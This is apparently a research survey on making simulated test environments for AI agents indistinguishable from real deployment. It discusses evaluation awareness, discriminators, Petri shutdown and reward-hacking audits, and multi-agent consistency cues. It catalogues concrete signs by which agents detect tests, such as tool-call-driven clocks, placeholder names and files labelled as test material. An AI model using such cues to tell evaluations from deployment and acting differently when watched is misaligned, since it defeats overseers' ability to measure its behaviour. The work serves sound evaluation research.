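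The library helped little in a scenario about shutdown, because the story itself was the main giveaway. In the scenario, the agent works through small coding tasks until an alert says that a new model will replace it, and it has permission to edit the script that would shut it down. Even with the library, the win rate was near 0%. When the researchers rewrote the scenario as a detailed machine-learning project, the rate rose to 15.0% without the library, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

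The reference set for these shutdown audits was different: ten Claude Code sessions, ten WildChat conversations with harmful requests or misuse, and ten in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. The 19.3% is therefore not directly comparable with the 32.8% for reward hacking.

The researchers also paired the real transcripts in this set with one another. Sonnet 4.5 mistook harmful conversations for tests most often, conversations with vulnerable users less often, and Claude Code sessions least often. An audit is therefore relatively likely to pass as real when paired with a harmful real conversation, and the shutdown scenario would probably have been identified as a test more often if it had been paired only with coding sessions. The bias was weaker when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, which suggests that models differ in what they mistake for a test.

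The suspicion that models expressed when asked rarely came up spontaneously. When Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 responded to the opening messages of harmful WildChat conversations, they mentioned a possible test only about 1% of the time.

A companion post, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, examines tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In its experiment, the auditor had a tool that wrote user messages in the style of real WildChat users. The tool raised the win rate from 23% to 47%, close to chance, when the judge saw only the first message of each conversation, but it did not improve the win rate when the judge saw the whole conversation.

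The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the tool, it cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases instead of 21%, but it still cited harmful content and overly neat narratives. When it mistook the real conversation for the test, it often cited harmful content but rarely a neat narrative. So harmful content makes this judge suspicious of both real and simulated conversations, whereas overly neat narratives do seem to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. This evidence is indirect, because a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its choice.

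A neat narrative does not fit well into either category of cue. The simulator produces it, but does so because it is steering the conversation towards the behaviour being tested. A simulated company could have the same fault if every email on a given morning concerned one ethical dilemma. In a real office, most of that morning's emails would be unrelated to it.

### The same task on both sides

Ahlqvist and colleagues matched tasks more closely in September 2026. They collected 50 real Claude Code sessions from fellows working on AI safety research and gave the auditor the first user message of each. The auditor tried to re-create the rest of the session. For each task, the target model compared the re-creation with the original session, once in each order, which gave 100 judgments per model. The researchers cut every transcript before the user's second message, so the target model saw one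 request and the work that followed, but no simulated replies from the user.

They also ran the agent inside the real Claude Code software, with a language model still simulating the results of its commands. This raised the win rate on three of the four models. Critique refinement, in which a copy of the target criticises the auditor's moves before they take effect, raised it on all four. But the best win rate from either method was still below 20% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. A win rate of 20% implies a TV of at least 0.37 on average within a task. Since both sides start from the same request, that difference must come from what happens afterwards.

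A second comparison used the same material but paired each re-creation with all 50 real sessions, most of which concerned other tasks. Ordinary Petri's win rate on Sonnet 4.6 was 31.3%, whereas even the better of the two methods stayed below 20% against the original session for the same task. The rate was probably higher because differences between tasks distract the judge. A real session with an unusual request may look odd, and a re-creation can beat it for that reason alone. When both sessions share the same request, faults in the surroundings are easier to see.

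This makes the institute's near-chance result harder to interpret. The two results do not contradict each other, because the experiments used different judges, simulations and real sessions. The choice of judge may explain part of the difference. In the comparison with all 50 sessions, ordinary Petri won 46.9% of pairs on Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 14.1% on Opus 4.8. Each model judged re-creations of its own work, so the figures mix the judge's ability with the agent's behaviour. Even so, they suggest that a simulation that passes with one model can fail with a stronger one.

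Another approach is to start with real usage and simulate as little as possible. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two examples from 2026. LURE, by Igor Ivanov and David Demitri Africa, replays a real agent session and adds a test prompt at the end, and its realism approaches that of genuine conversations. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI removed identifying details from real conversations and had a new model respond to the opening part of each. The model showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as models do in real traffic. Lim and Neo applied their realism measure to 90 continuations of ten real coding sessions.

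A replayed past contains few environment-driven cues because it actually happened. The remaining cues are more likely to appear where the replay ends, if the new request doesn't follow naturally from the old work, or in what the simulator produces afterward. Continuing from a replay is also harder in a shared world. To continue the client agent's real Tuesday from noon, the builders would have to restore the calendar, task board and chat channel as they stood at noon, along with whatever the other three agents remembered of the morning.

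### A discriminator for simulated flies

One trained discriminator already works on a world that several agents share, though the agents are fruit flies. *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting* (Eyjolfsdottir and Branson, 2026) trained a neural network to predict a fly's next movement from an estimate of what that fly could see and touch. The data came from videos of groups of about nine flies, with 19 points tracked on each fly's body. In a simulation, the network moves each fly separately, then the software updates all their positions and calculates what each fly senses next. Nothing controls the group as a whole, so chasing and courtship arise from flies reacting to one another.

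The results look convincing. Simulated flies chase each other, extend a wing in courtship, avoid collisions and walk with a realistic gait. They extended a wing 7% of the time, compared with 6% for real flies in the data.

The researchers then trained a small neural network to label single frames as real or simulated. One version received 29 numbers describing the fly's position and posture, and another received their rates of change. They tested each version on frames not used in training. As a control, they trained the same kind of network to separate two halves of the real data, and it was right about 50% of the time, as expected.

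On posture, the discriminator's accuracy over the first 64 simulated frames was as low as 0.65. On velocity, it was 0.92 from the first four simulated frames alone, which implies a TV of at least 0.84 if real and simulated frames are equally common. The simulation had almost no time to drift in four frames, so the error must lie in the individual steps. Eyjolfsdottir and Branson trace much of it to the movements that their network predicts as a single best estimate instead of sampling from a range of possibilities. Those predictions are biased towards no movement. The discrepancies are too subtle for experts to notice by eye.

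Some of the difference appeared only when the discriminator saw several features together. Accuracy was 0.52 to 0.53 on single features that the network did sample, such as the velocity of one wing, so each of these looked almost exactly right. Accuracy rose to 0.63 with both wings together, because their movements were poorly coordinated. A simulated office could have a similar flaw if reply times and message lengths each had realistic distributions but long messages arrived unrealistically fast.

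A discriminator can also favour a bad simulation if it relies on the wrong features. In one version of the model, most flies stood still, even when others walked through them. This version did well against the posture discriminator because a motionless fly keeps its starting posture, which was real. The version that did best against the velocity discriminator had flies that took up impossible poses and escaped from the arena. Similarly, a simulated office where nobody did anything could pass a discriminator that checked only whether calendars and task boards were plausible.

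The discriminator received one fly in one frame, so it did not test social behaviour directly. In example simulations from the main model, only the males are simulated, and the females repeat their paths from the original video. A female may therefore not react to a male who approaches her. A classifier given only the male's posture and movement can't detect this, but someone who compared the two flies might.

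### When other agents appear in the trace

In a shared world, an agent's trace includes messages from colleagues who may be AI models. A discriminator may treat a colleague's machine-like prose as a sign of simulation even when colleagues at the real company write the same way.

*Trilemma* (2026) deals with this problem in a simulated workplace where agents communicate through Slack. A model labels remarks in the agents' reasoning that treat the workplace as artificial. It uses "mechanics" for remarks about how the environment runs, such as "Time advances very slowly between calls", and "fictionality" for doubts about whether the people and the world are real. One agent wondered, "Are Alice and Carol actual AI agents too?" In this workplace, every employee has an AI assistant and either may reply, so the labelling model starts with a description of what is true inside the simulated world.

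A discriminator for the four-agent company would need a similar description, stating that all four workers are AI agents, that they wake when a message arrives, and that some can answer within seconds. Without this description, the discriminator may mostly measure how unusual a company staffed by AI agents looks. The simulated and real traces must come with the same description, or the discriminator can use the difference to tell them apart.

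The question must also distinguish a simulation from a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) measures awareness of simulation and awareness of testing separately in runs that Petri simulated. In a majority of their runs, most of the models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. Many transcripts contained both statements that the services were real and statements that they were simulated. Statements that they were real were more frequent for every model except GPT-6 Astra.

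Kissane and colleagues tell the judge that one transcript comes from a synthetic evaluation, which implies both that the environment was simulated and that the agent was being tested. This works when every simulated transcript is a test and every real one is ordinary use. But a real company may let its agents practise on a copy of the calendar without testing them, and an evaluator can test an agent on live services. For a simulated office, it would be better to ask separately whether the environment was simulated and whether someone was testing the agent.

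A single verdict on a whole trace may also miss a suspicion that came and went. The client agent might doubt the calendar at ten o'clock and trust it again by noon. Researchers could instead ask about the calendar, the chat channel and each colleague separately, and have the discriminator point to the message that aroused its suspicion. They should question a copy of the agent or wait until the run is over. An agent questioned during the run may tell its colleagues about the question, and the rest of the run will then differ from an undisturbed one.

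Matching tasks also becomes harder. Ahlqvist and colleagues could fix the first request and stop before the user spoke again. In the four-agent company, requests arrive from other agents all day and depend on what the client agent has already done. Researchers could give both worlds the same calendar, task board and opening instructions, but the two would soon diverge. If they stopped at the first message from another agent, they would discard most of what makes the world a shared one. If they kept the whole day, the agents would end up doing different work, and the judge's accuracy could again depend on differences in the work rather than in the surroundings.

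Even with a perfect match, a discriminator that reads only one agent's trace could not detect that the planning agent received a message at 9:25 that the client agent did not send until 9:40.

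## Many views of one world

Two views of a simulated world can each look real but contradict each other. For example, a message may arrive in one view before it has been sent in the other. Such a mismatch can reveal that the world is simulated.

### Two agents read one record

Suppose the client agent and the planning agent both look up the same k-bit record, and every value is equally likely. In deployment, the record sits in one database, so both agents read the same value. In a faulty simulation, a language model makes up the record separately for each agent, so each reads its own random value.

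A discriminator that sees only one agent's view can't do better than chance. The agent reads a random k-bit value in both worlds, so TV for that view is 0. More runs don't help if the discriminator still sees only that agent's view of each one.

For the pair of views, deployment gives a probability of 2^(−k) to each of the 2^k combinations in which the records match, and 0 to all others. The simulation gives 2^(−2k) to every combination. Deployment is the more likely source only when the records match, so

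TV = 2^k × (2^(−k) − 2^(−2k)) = 1 − 2^(−k).

This is 0.5 for a one-bit record and 0.999 for a ten-bit record. The best discriminator calls the pair simulated whenever the records differ. It never wrongly flags a real pair, and it misses a simulated pair only when the two random values match.

In the four-agent company, the record might be the owner of a ticket on the task board. If each of the four agents is equally likely to own it, the record holds two bits and TV is 0.75. The client agent's board might show that the coding agent owns the ticket while the planning agent's board shows that the accounts agent does, and each board would look ordinary on its own.

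Real records are seldom so evenly spread. If value v has probability p(v), two independent draws match with probability Σ p(v)², and TV is 1 − Σ p(v)². If a weekly call takes place at ten o'clock in 90% of weeks and at two in the rest, for example, two made-up calendars would agree 82% of the time, and TV would be only 0.18. Contradictions are therefore most likely in facts that are hard to guess, such as an invoice number or the exact wording of a message.

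A simulation might also make this mistake only occasionally. If it draws separate records in one run out of twenty and is otherwise faithful, TV is a twentieth of what it was. But agents share many facts in a working day. If they share fifty, and each has an independent 1% chance of differing between two views, about 40% of days will contain at least one contradiction.

Comparing the views two at a time can miss inconsistencies among three. Suppose the client agent sees one invoice, the coding agent sees another, and the accounts agent sees their total. If the final digits of the invoices are evenly spread and the simulation picks the total's final digit at random, any two of the three digits look exactly as they would in deployment, but all three together fail to add up nine times out of ten.

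These calculations assume that the discriminator has the joint trace. Agents inside the world would first have to tell each other what they had read, and how much communication that takes is a separate problem.

### Kinds of joint cue

Contradictory records are one of several signs that can appear when someone compares views.

| Cue | Example in the four-agent company | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
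| Disagreement about state | The call is at two in one agent's calendar and at three in another's | Two views of the same item at the same time |
| Edits that vanish | The planning agent moves a card, but the coding agent later finds it in its old column | A change and later views of the same item |
| Impossible order of events | An agent answers a message before its colleague has sent it | Timestamps across traces |
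| Clocks that move with tool calls | No time passes while an agent writes a long plan, but the clock jumps when it opens the calendar | Clock readings and the number of calls |
| Simultaneous edits resolved wrongly | Two agents assign a ticket to different owners at the same moment, and each sees its own choice stand | The final state in every view |
| Population-level regularities | Everyone writes messages of the same length and in the same style | Many messages or runs, alongside real ones |

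An agent can notice some of these in its own trace by counting its tool calls, watching the clock, or moving a card and looking again later. The joint trace adds cases where one agent makes the change and another sees the result, and it shows whether two agents' clocks agree.

Whether these signs distinguish the simulation from deployment depends on how often real systems do the same things.

### When perfect consistency is a cue

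People in a real workplace can see different versions of the same data at the same time. A company may keep several copies of a database, and a change takes time to reach them all. A phone that has been offline may show yesterday's calendar, and a browser tab left open since the morning may show an old task board. Engineers call an outdated result a stale read. Many large systems promise only "eventual consistency", meaning that the copies will eventually agree once people stop making changes.

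A simulation in which every agent always sees the latest state may therefore be too consistent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of calendar readings in deployment are stale and none are in the simulation. One reading gives a TV of 0.05. Over fifty independent readings, deployment produces at least one stale reading 92% of the time, so a discriminator that labels every record without a stale reading as simulated has an advantage of 0.92.

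Adding random contradictions would not solve this. A stale calendar shows a time the call was once scheduled for, and it normally shows the new time after a refresh. A calendar invented by a language model may show a time nobody ever chose, and yet another time after a refresh. A discriminator that knows the call's history can tell the two calendars apart, even if both worlds contain the same number of contradictions.

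The same applies to the order of events. The clocks on two computers may differ slightly, so a reply can carry an earlier timestamp than the message it answers. In a real company, a one-second difference could easily arise this way, but a fifteen-minute difference would be harder to explain. To get this right, builders need real logs that show how long changes take to spread and how far clocks drift.

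### Generated worlds with two players

*MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether two players' views show the same world in versions of Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Normally, a game engine stores the position of every block and draws each player's view from those positions. In the three systems tested, a neural network generates the players' video directly from their earlier views and their controls. Gamma-World and the multiplayer version of Solaris generate both players' views together. The third system is a single-player variant of Solaris.

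The benchmark has 495 cases and ten measures. The table gives scores out of 100 on four of those measures and includes recordings from the real game engine for comparison.

| Measure | Cases | Game engine | Gamma-World | Solaris, multiplayer | Solaris, single-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State synchronisation | 120 | 86.67 | 36.67 | 32.50 | 8.33 |
| State persistence | 50 | 86.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
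| Simultaneous placement | 30 | 83.33 | 3.33 | 16.67 | 0.00 |
| Same building after an absence | 20 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the synchronisation cases, one or both players place or destroy a block at a marked spot. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then checks whether the action worked and whether both views show the same number of changed blocks in the right place. For placed blocks, it also checks the material. In the persistence cases, one player changes a block, and the other later returns to the spot and should find the change still there. In the last measure, a building stays out of both players' sight for 3.5 seconds before the second player turns towards it.

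The simultaneous placements come closest to the two-record example. Two players try to put blocks of different materials in the same place at the same time. Either could succeed, but afterwards both views should show the same block. The single-player variant showed each player a block in that player's own colour. Each video showed a successful placement, so the mismatch could be seen only by comparing the two.

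These scores measure consistency in video worlds and don't come from discriminators. But a simple discriminator that called a world generated whenever a persistence case failed would have flagged 92% of Gamma-World's cases and 14% of the engine's, for an advantage of 0.78.

Some of that advantage would come from failures that a discriminator could detect in one player's video, without using memory or comparing views. Xu and colleagues found that the generated systems often failed at basic movement and placement. Sometimes the requested block never appeared, or the camera did not turn far enough for the edited spot to leave the view. The scores therefore don't show how much of the gap is visible only in the joint trace.

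The engine's own scores are a useful control. It keeps a single state for both players, so most of the points it loses are presumably due to the camera angle or the judging, which counts unclear images as failures. A perfect simulation would probably also score about 86 on persistence, so a generated world shouldn't need 100 to pass. To check the automatic scoring further, three people judged each of 300 pairs of videos. Their overall ranking of the four systems matched the automatic ranking.

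The benchmark also tests a joint cue that is easy to overlook in an office. In the generated worlds, one player's controls could move the other player's camera. The engine scored 93.89 for keeping the controls separate, and no generated system scored above 48.35. The equivalent in the four-agent company would be one agent's calendar changing because another agent wrote in its own private notes.

A language model that makes up tool results for each agent separately is like the single-player variant, and a server that stores the state is like the engine. The scores may not carry over to text. A model can probably keep a meeting time consistent more easily than it can redraw a building from another angle. But the Minecraft clips last seconds, while a simulation of an office may have to keep the meeting time consistent for weeks.

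### Simulated crowds

A group of agents can agree on every fact and still look artificial because its members are too alike. In *MiroBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues compared simulated discussions with 4,292 real Reddit threads about credit cards, laptops, mobile phones, cameras and headphones. They scored each thread on 12 measures and compared the simulated and real scores using statistical tests, without a discriminator model.

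Several of the measures apply only to a whole thread, such as the average similarity in meaning between pairs of comments, the variation in comment length, and the depth of the replies. A reader who saw one comment at a time could not calculate any of these.

With GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, the threads from OASIS, a social-media simulator, differed significantly from real ones on all 12 measures in all five subjects. SynthPAI, a simulator that writes comments from made-up user profiles, did a little better. Up to four measures showed no significant difference on a test of whether one group's scores tend to be higher than the other's, but every measure differed on a test that compares the whole shape of the two distributions. Rewriting the prompts to bring the simulated threads closer to real ones helped only slightly. With the new prompts, at most three measures showed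 no significant difference on the first test, and at most one on the second.

As a control, Yu and colleagues repeatedly drew two samples of real threads on the same subject and compared them with the same tests. About 95% of these comparisons found no significant difference, as expected with a 5% significance threshold. Variation among real Reddit threads therefore does not by itself explain why the simulated threads failed.

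One of their simulated threads shows the kind of difference the scores detect. A student with little money asks whether an American Express Platinum card is worth its annual fee. Almost every reply recommends keeping the Apple Card unless the student travels a lot. Seventeen of the first 23 replies introduce the writer with a phrase such as "As a travel enthusiast" or "As a cautious accountant". Any one of these replies could pass for a real one. In the real threads, people also react in a few words, ask narrow questions and mention details such as whether a card is available in Canada.

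Such uniformity might be realistic in the four-agent company, since agents running on the same model will probably write alike. The simulation should match the amount of variety in the reference set, which may be much less than on Reddit.

A population-level cue may also come from outside the agents. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that convincing individual agents are not enough to produce a realistic society. A group's behavior also depends on what each member can see, when each one acts and what rules the environment imposes. For instance, if a simulator shows every agent the same forum question and collects all the answers at once, many agents may give the same advice. On a real forum, someone who sees that advice already posted may not post at all. Making the agents more convincing would not fix this, but letting them answer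 at different times and see earlier replies might.

Li and Tao also criticise researchers for supporting claims about simulated societies with a few selected transcripts and saying little about how much results vary between runs. This is a particular problem for population-level cues, which may appear only across many runs.

### Suspicion in a simulated workplace

*Trilemma* mainly studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, but its Slack workspace also shows what agents inside a shared world notice. Four employees ask their AI assistants to divide up the work for the team's next project cycle. Alice and Carol are data scientists, Bob is an engineer and Dan is a product manager. A fifth assistant acts for their manager, Mary. All five assistants run on the same model and have half an hour to fill in a shared board.

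The roles require either Alice or Carol to work with Bob. Both have told friends privately that they want to avoid him because he has harassed them. Their assistants can read those messages but have instructions not to reveal them, and Dan's assistant keeps asking for reasons.

The researchers ran this 70 times, ten with each of seven open models, producing 350 agent traces. The model that labels remarks in the agents' reasoning initially flagged 140 traces. After discarding remarks that only described the simulated workplace accurately, the researchers counted 90 agents, or 26%, that suspected an evaluation. Another 38 noticed only that the environment was simulated.

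| Agent acting for | Suspected an evaluation, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Dan | 26 |
| Carol | 24 |
| Alice | 17 |
| Bob | 12 |
| Mary | 11 |

The differences between roles are hard to interpret. Alice and Carol have equivalent roles in this experiment, yet their agents' counts differ by seven, so Dan's lead over either could be mostly chance. The contrast with Bob's and Mary's agents is larger, and may reflect how directly each agent was involved in the dispute. The choice of model mattered much more. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 cases, and suspicion of an evaluation appeared in at most 18% of any other model's traces.

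Most of the suspicion concerned the task. Of the 90 agents, 73 reasoned about what the scenario was meant to test or achieve, and 34 called the situation a test or simulation outright. But 58 also treated the people, the world or the data as made up, often because of an odd detail. One of Mary's agents wondered whether the environment had written a response for Mary in advance. Dan's agents had such doubts especially often, in 23 of their 26 suspicious traces. They chaired the discussion and questioned both data scientists, so they may have had more chances to notice something odd.

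The 38 agents that noticed only that the environment was simulated mostly wrote about the clock. One of Bob's agents worked out that every check for new messages advanced the time by about five seconds, so four minutes would take about 48 checks. Thirty of the 38 ran on two GLM models, and agents on those models rarely went on to suspect a test.

With no real workplace for comparison, these counts don't give an advantage. Whether suspicious agents acted differently is a separate question.

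The study also shows how a shared world can go wrong when software stores its state. In a variation of the experiment, Bob's calendar had only one free hour, from four to five in the afternoon. If an agent asked for a single day by entering the same start and end date, a fault in the calendar tool made it return an empty calendar, even though the stored calendar was correct. Bob's agent would then conclude that he was free all day and suggest a time when he was busy. The researchers left out eight runs in which Bob's agent had misread the calendar.

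An agent that encounters a contradiction may also blame a colleague. In 82 other runs, under stricter instructions about confidentiality, a judge looked for moments when one agent came to believe or suspect that another was being untruthful. It found 187 in 60 of the runs, and about half concerned what someone had said or agreed earlier. These suspicions were often reasonable, because agents in this setting do mislead one another. But if a faulty simulator gave Alice's and Carol's agents different accounts of the same conversation, each might conclude that the other was lying. A discriminator with the joint trace could check what each had received.

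### Clocks and cold starts in a lunar habitat

Agents noticed similar faults in a single-agent simulation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put an agent in charge of life support for four people in a simulated lunar habitat to test whether hostile messages could persuade it to switch the equipment off. In early trials, agents worked out that the habitat was a simulation, and some of their reports explained how they could tell.

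On the first shift, the equipment readings were all zero because the plant had never run. Sensor timestamps counted up from zero, and the crew had placeholder names. Two readings taken during one shift had the same timestamp. One agent recognised the underlying software, BioSim, from its sensor names and the way it reported data. Another read files outside its workspace and found the attack labelled as test material.

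The habitat's state also contained contradictions. Crew members briefly disappeared from their compartments, and displayed units sometimes did not match the controls. A single agent can notice these contradictions because it sees the same thing twice, or in two places. In a shared world, two different agents may make those observations, and neither would see anything wrong.

Habdank corrected these faults. The plant now ran for 24 simulated hours before the agent arrived, the sensors used calendar dates, and the crew had the names of living astronauts. To unfreeze the clock, he made every tool call advance the time slightly. The same behaviour revealed that the clock in *Trilemma* was simulated, so the correction may have replaced one cue with another. A clock that follows real elapsed time would avoid both cues, but it is hard to use in a simulation that must cover several days in a few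 hours. If several agents share a clock that advances with tool calls, one agent's calls may also make it jump for colleagues who have done nothing.

After the corrections, the agents almost stopped mentioning a simulation in their end-of-shift reports. Words such as "simulation" appeared in three reports across 672 episodes, and the agent did not claim to be in one in any of them. In its recorded reasoning, however, xAI's Grok 4.7 used such words before any hostile message arrived in 54 of 72 episodes, nearly always starting with its first look at the plant. Its predecessor, Grok 4.6, did so in 11 of 140 episodes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in one of 33.

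The newer Grok wrote more reasoning, but it also used the words far more often per page, so length doesn't explain the difference. Some uses may not express suspicion, because an agent can call its own calculations a simulation. Even so, a builder who had read only the reports would have thought the problem was solved. Nobody has logs from a crewed lunar habitat, so there is no reference set to show how often the same models would use those words in a real one.

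## Discriminators that communicate

The agents in the four-agent company cannot see a joint trace. They would find a contradiction between two calendars only if one agent mentioned the time of the call and another noticed that its own calendar showed a different time. Whether a group recognises a simulation therefore depends on what its members tell one another as well as on what they see.

Researchers could organise a group of discriminators in at least five ways.

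| Arrangement | How it works | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Each judge gives a verdict without talking to the others, and the majority wins | How far the judges' mistakes cancel out |
| Joint-trace judge | One judge reads every agent's trace | How much one model can extract from the whole run |
| Message budget | Each judge reads one view and may send a fixed amount of text | How much agents would have to tell each other to expose the simulation |
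| Open discussion | Each judge reads one view, and all of them talk freely before they answer | What a group finds in practice, including any errors its members talk each other into |
| Acting group | The agents work in the running world, may test it, and answer afterwards | Whether the world withstands deliberate investigation |

The group gain is the advantage of a communicating group minus that of its best single member on the same runs. If the best member has an advantage of 0.30 and the group reaches 0.45, the gain is 0.15. The gain is negative if the other members cause the group to do worse than its best member alone. The same subtraction works for members who vote without communicating.

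A group of discriminators can do better than a single one because its members' mistakes cancel out, or because their combined views contain evidence that no single view does. Builders would want to know which of these happened. If mistakes cancelled out, the cues were in the single views, and a better single discriminator might have found them. If the views had to be combined, the simulation has a fault that single-view tests cannot detect.

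### Averaging out mistakes

Five judges who are each right 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, reach 68% by majority vote. The vote is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If the judges are equally accurate on real and simulated traces, the vote raises the advantage from 0.20 to about 0.37. If all five judges always make the same mistakes, the vote's accuracy stays at 60%.

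A vote among copies of one model can correct errors that vary from copy to copy, but not errors that every copy makes. Each copy might have an independent 60% chance of judging any given trace correctly, in which case a majority vote would be more accurate than a single copy. But the copies could also all be right on the same 60% of traces and wrong on the rest, and then voting would not help.

When all the judges read the same view, their vote also cannot beat the best possible discriminator for that view. In the earlier example of the moved call, TV was 0.20, so a panel of any size could be right at most 60% of the time on balanced data. Judges who each reached 60% would all flag the immediate replies and make the same mistakes.

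Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, since a majority vote also gives the weaker models as much weight as the best one.

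Choosing better or more varied judges may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found weak evidence, from only 46 questions, that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors.

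These rates of agreement don't carry over directly to discriminators. There are only two possible answers to whether a trace is simulated, so two judges that are both wrong about a trace must have given the same answer. We should instead measure whether discriminators are wrong about the same traces. Judges from different developers may differ somewhat in which traces they get wrong, since Kissane and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was less inclined than Sonnet 4.5 to mistake harmful real conversations for tests.

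People's errors can be much more varied. *Warning*, an experiment on whether listeners recognise synthetic speech, reports an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.76 for individual listeners. Averaging the listeners' answers for each clip raised it to between 0.94 and 0.96, although the listeners never spoke to one another. Panels that mix people and models may do better still. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) found in *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* that people and detection software made different mistakes, so combining them improved accuracy. A panel of discriminators that included a few people could therefore be more useful than a larger panel of models, though people would struggle to read four agents' logs in any quantity.

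### Combining views

In the two-record example, a faulty simulation makes up a k-bit record separately for each agent, and a discriminator that sees both views has an advantage of 1 − 2^(−k). The agents need to communicate very little to expose the fault themselves.

They can use a hash, a short code computed from a longer record. The two agents choose a hash function at random beforehand, and both use it. The client agent sends the c-bit code for its record. The planning agent computes the code for its own record and calls the world simulated if the two codes differ. In deployment the records match, so the codes match and there are no false alarms. In the simulation the records differ with probability 1 − 2^(−k), and different records produce different codes with probability 1 − 2^(−c). The advantage is therefore

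(1 − 2^(−k)) × (1 − 2^(−c)).

With ten-bit records and a three-bit hash, this is 0.87. A single bit would give 0.50, and sending the whole record would give 0.999.

Choosing the hash function at random protects against errors that follow a pattern. If the agents always compared the last digit of an invoice number, they would never notice a simulation that got last digits right and earlier ones wrong. A randomly chosen hash catches any given mismatch with the same probability, wherever it is in the record.

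Agents could hash a list of fifty shared facts into a three-bit code, which would expose a contradiction anywhere in the list seven times out of eight. But if stale readings are as common in deployment as in the earlier example, a list of fifty will nearly always contain a mismatch there too, and the code can't show whether the mismatch is an ordinary error. The agents would then have to tell each other in ordinary sentences which fact differs and how, and use some judgement about what real offices get wrong.

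The calculation also assumes that both agents know which record to compare. In practice, neither knows what the other has seen, and language models handle this badly. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents 65 tasks in which a group must pool facts to find the right answer. In one, four agents who don't know that their information differs choose an escape route. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill, which makes the hill look like a poor choice. One agent alone knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another alone knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined.

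Across 15 models, groups that discussed such tasks chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent that received all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to screen most of the tasks, and kept only those that agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with their own share. The gap before discussion is therefore by design, and the finding is that discussion closed little of it. Agents used a fact once someone had stated it, but they mostly talked about what everyone already knew and rarely asked what the others might have seen.

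People have the same trouble to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, human accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents who had all the facts.

A simulation with joint faults would put discriminators in a similar position. Each view looks ordinary, so the evidence they share suggests "real", and the contradiction lies in details that no discriminator has a reason to mention. Researchers could help by telling the discriminators that their views differ, which Li and colleagues did not tell their agents, and by having each discriminator list the exact times, names and numbers it saw before any of them gives an opinion. A simple structured protocol substantially improved results in the pooling tasks.

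Investigators have long compared accounts in this way. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* reviews research on interviewing several suspects about one event. It lists consistency between their accounts as one of the cues that a lone suspect can't provide.

The joint-trace judge has all the logs from the start, so it doesn't need to pool information. That makes it the natural comparison for a group that talks, but a group might still outperform it. The single agents in the pooling experiment received a short list of facts, whereas four agents' logs for one working day might run to hundreds of pages. A judge could easily overlook one calendar entry in that much text. Four members who each read one log carefully might find more, provided they share the right details.

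### What discussion does to verdicts

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of discussion on three open models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. Three copies of a model answered each of 2,400 questions, then read one another's answers and reasoning and answered again, for three rounds. In a control called reflection, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's.

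For two of the models, the majority after debate was right about 1.2 percentage points more often than the majority of first answers. For the third, the gain was half a point and could have been chance. Debate took more computing than the first answers, so reflection, or reconsidering alone, is the fairer comparison. Debate clearly beat reflection only for Llama, largely because reflection had made Llama worse.

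Debate had a more consistent effect on shared mistakes. All three copies ended up agreeing on a wrong answer more often than after reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' being right, three copies are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. That is three when their errors are independent and one when they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds, on questions where the copies had at first disagreed, three debaters were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters. Three copies that had only reflected were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

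A unanimous verdict from discriminators that have conferred is therefore weak evidence that they are right. When the copies began split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. If two of three discriminators wrongly take quick replies as a sign of simulation, the third is likely to end up agreeing with them.

The written arguments may not show why a member changed its answer. Batra and colleagues made the models choose right after reading the other answers, before writing any reasoning. For one model, Qwen, 65.4% of the changed answers were already in place by then, compared with 22.3% of changes during reflection. To test which cue persuaded a group, researchers can remove the message that mentions it and run the discussion again.

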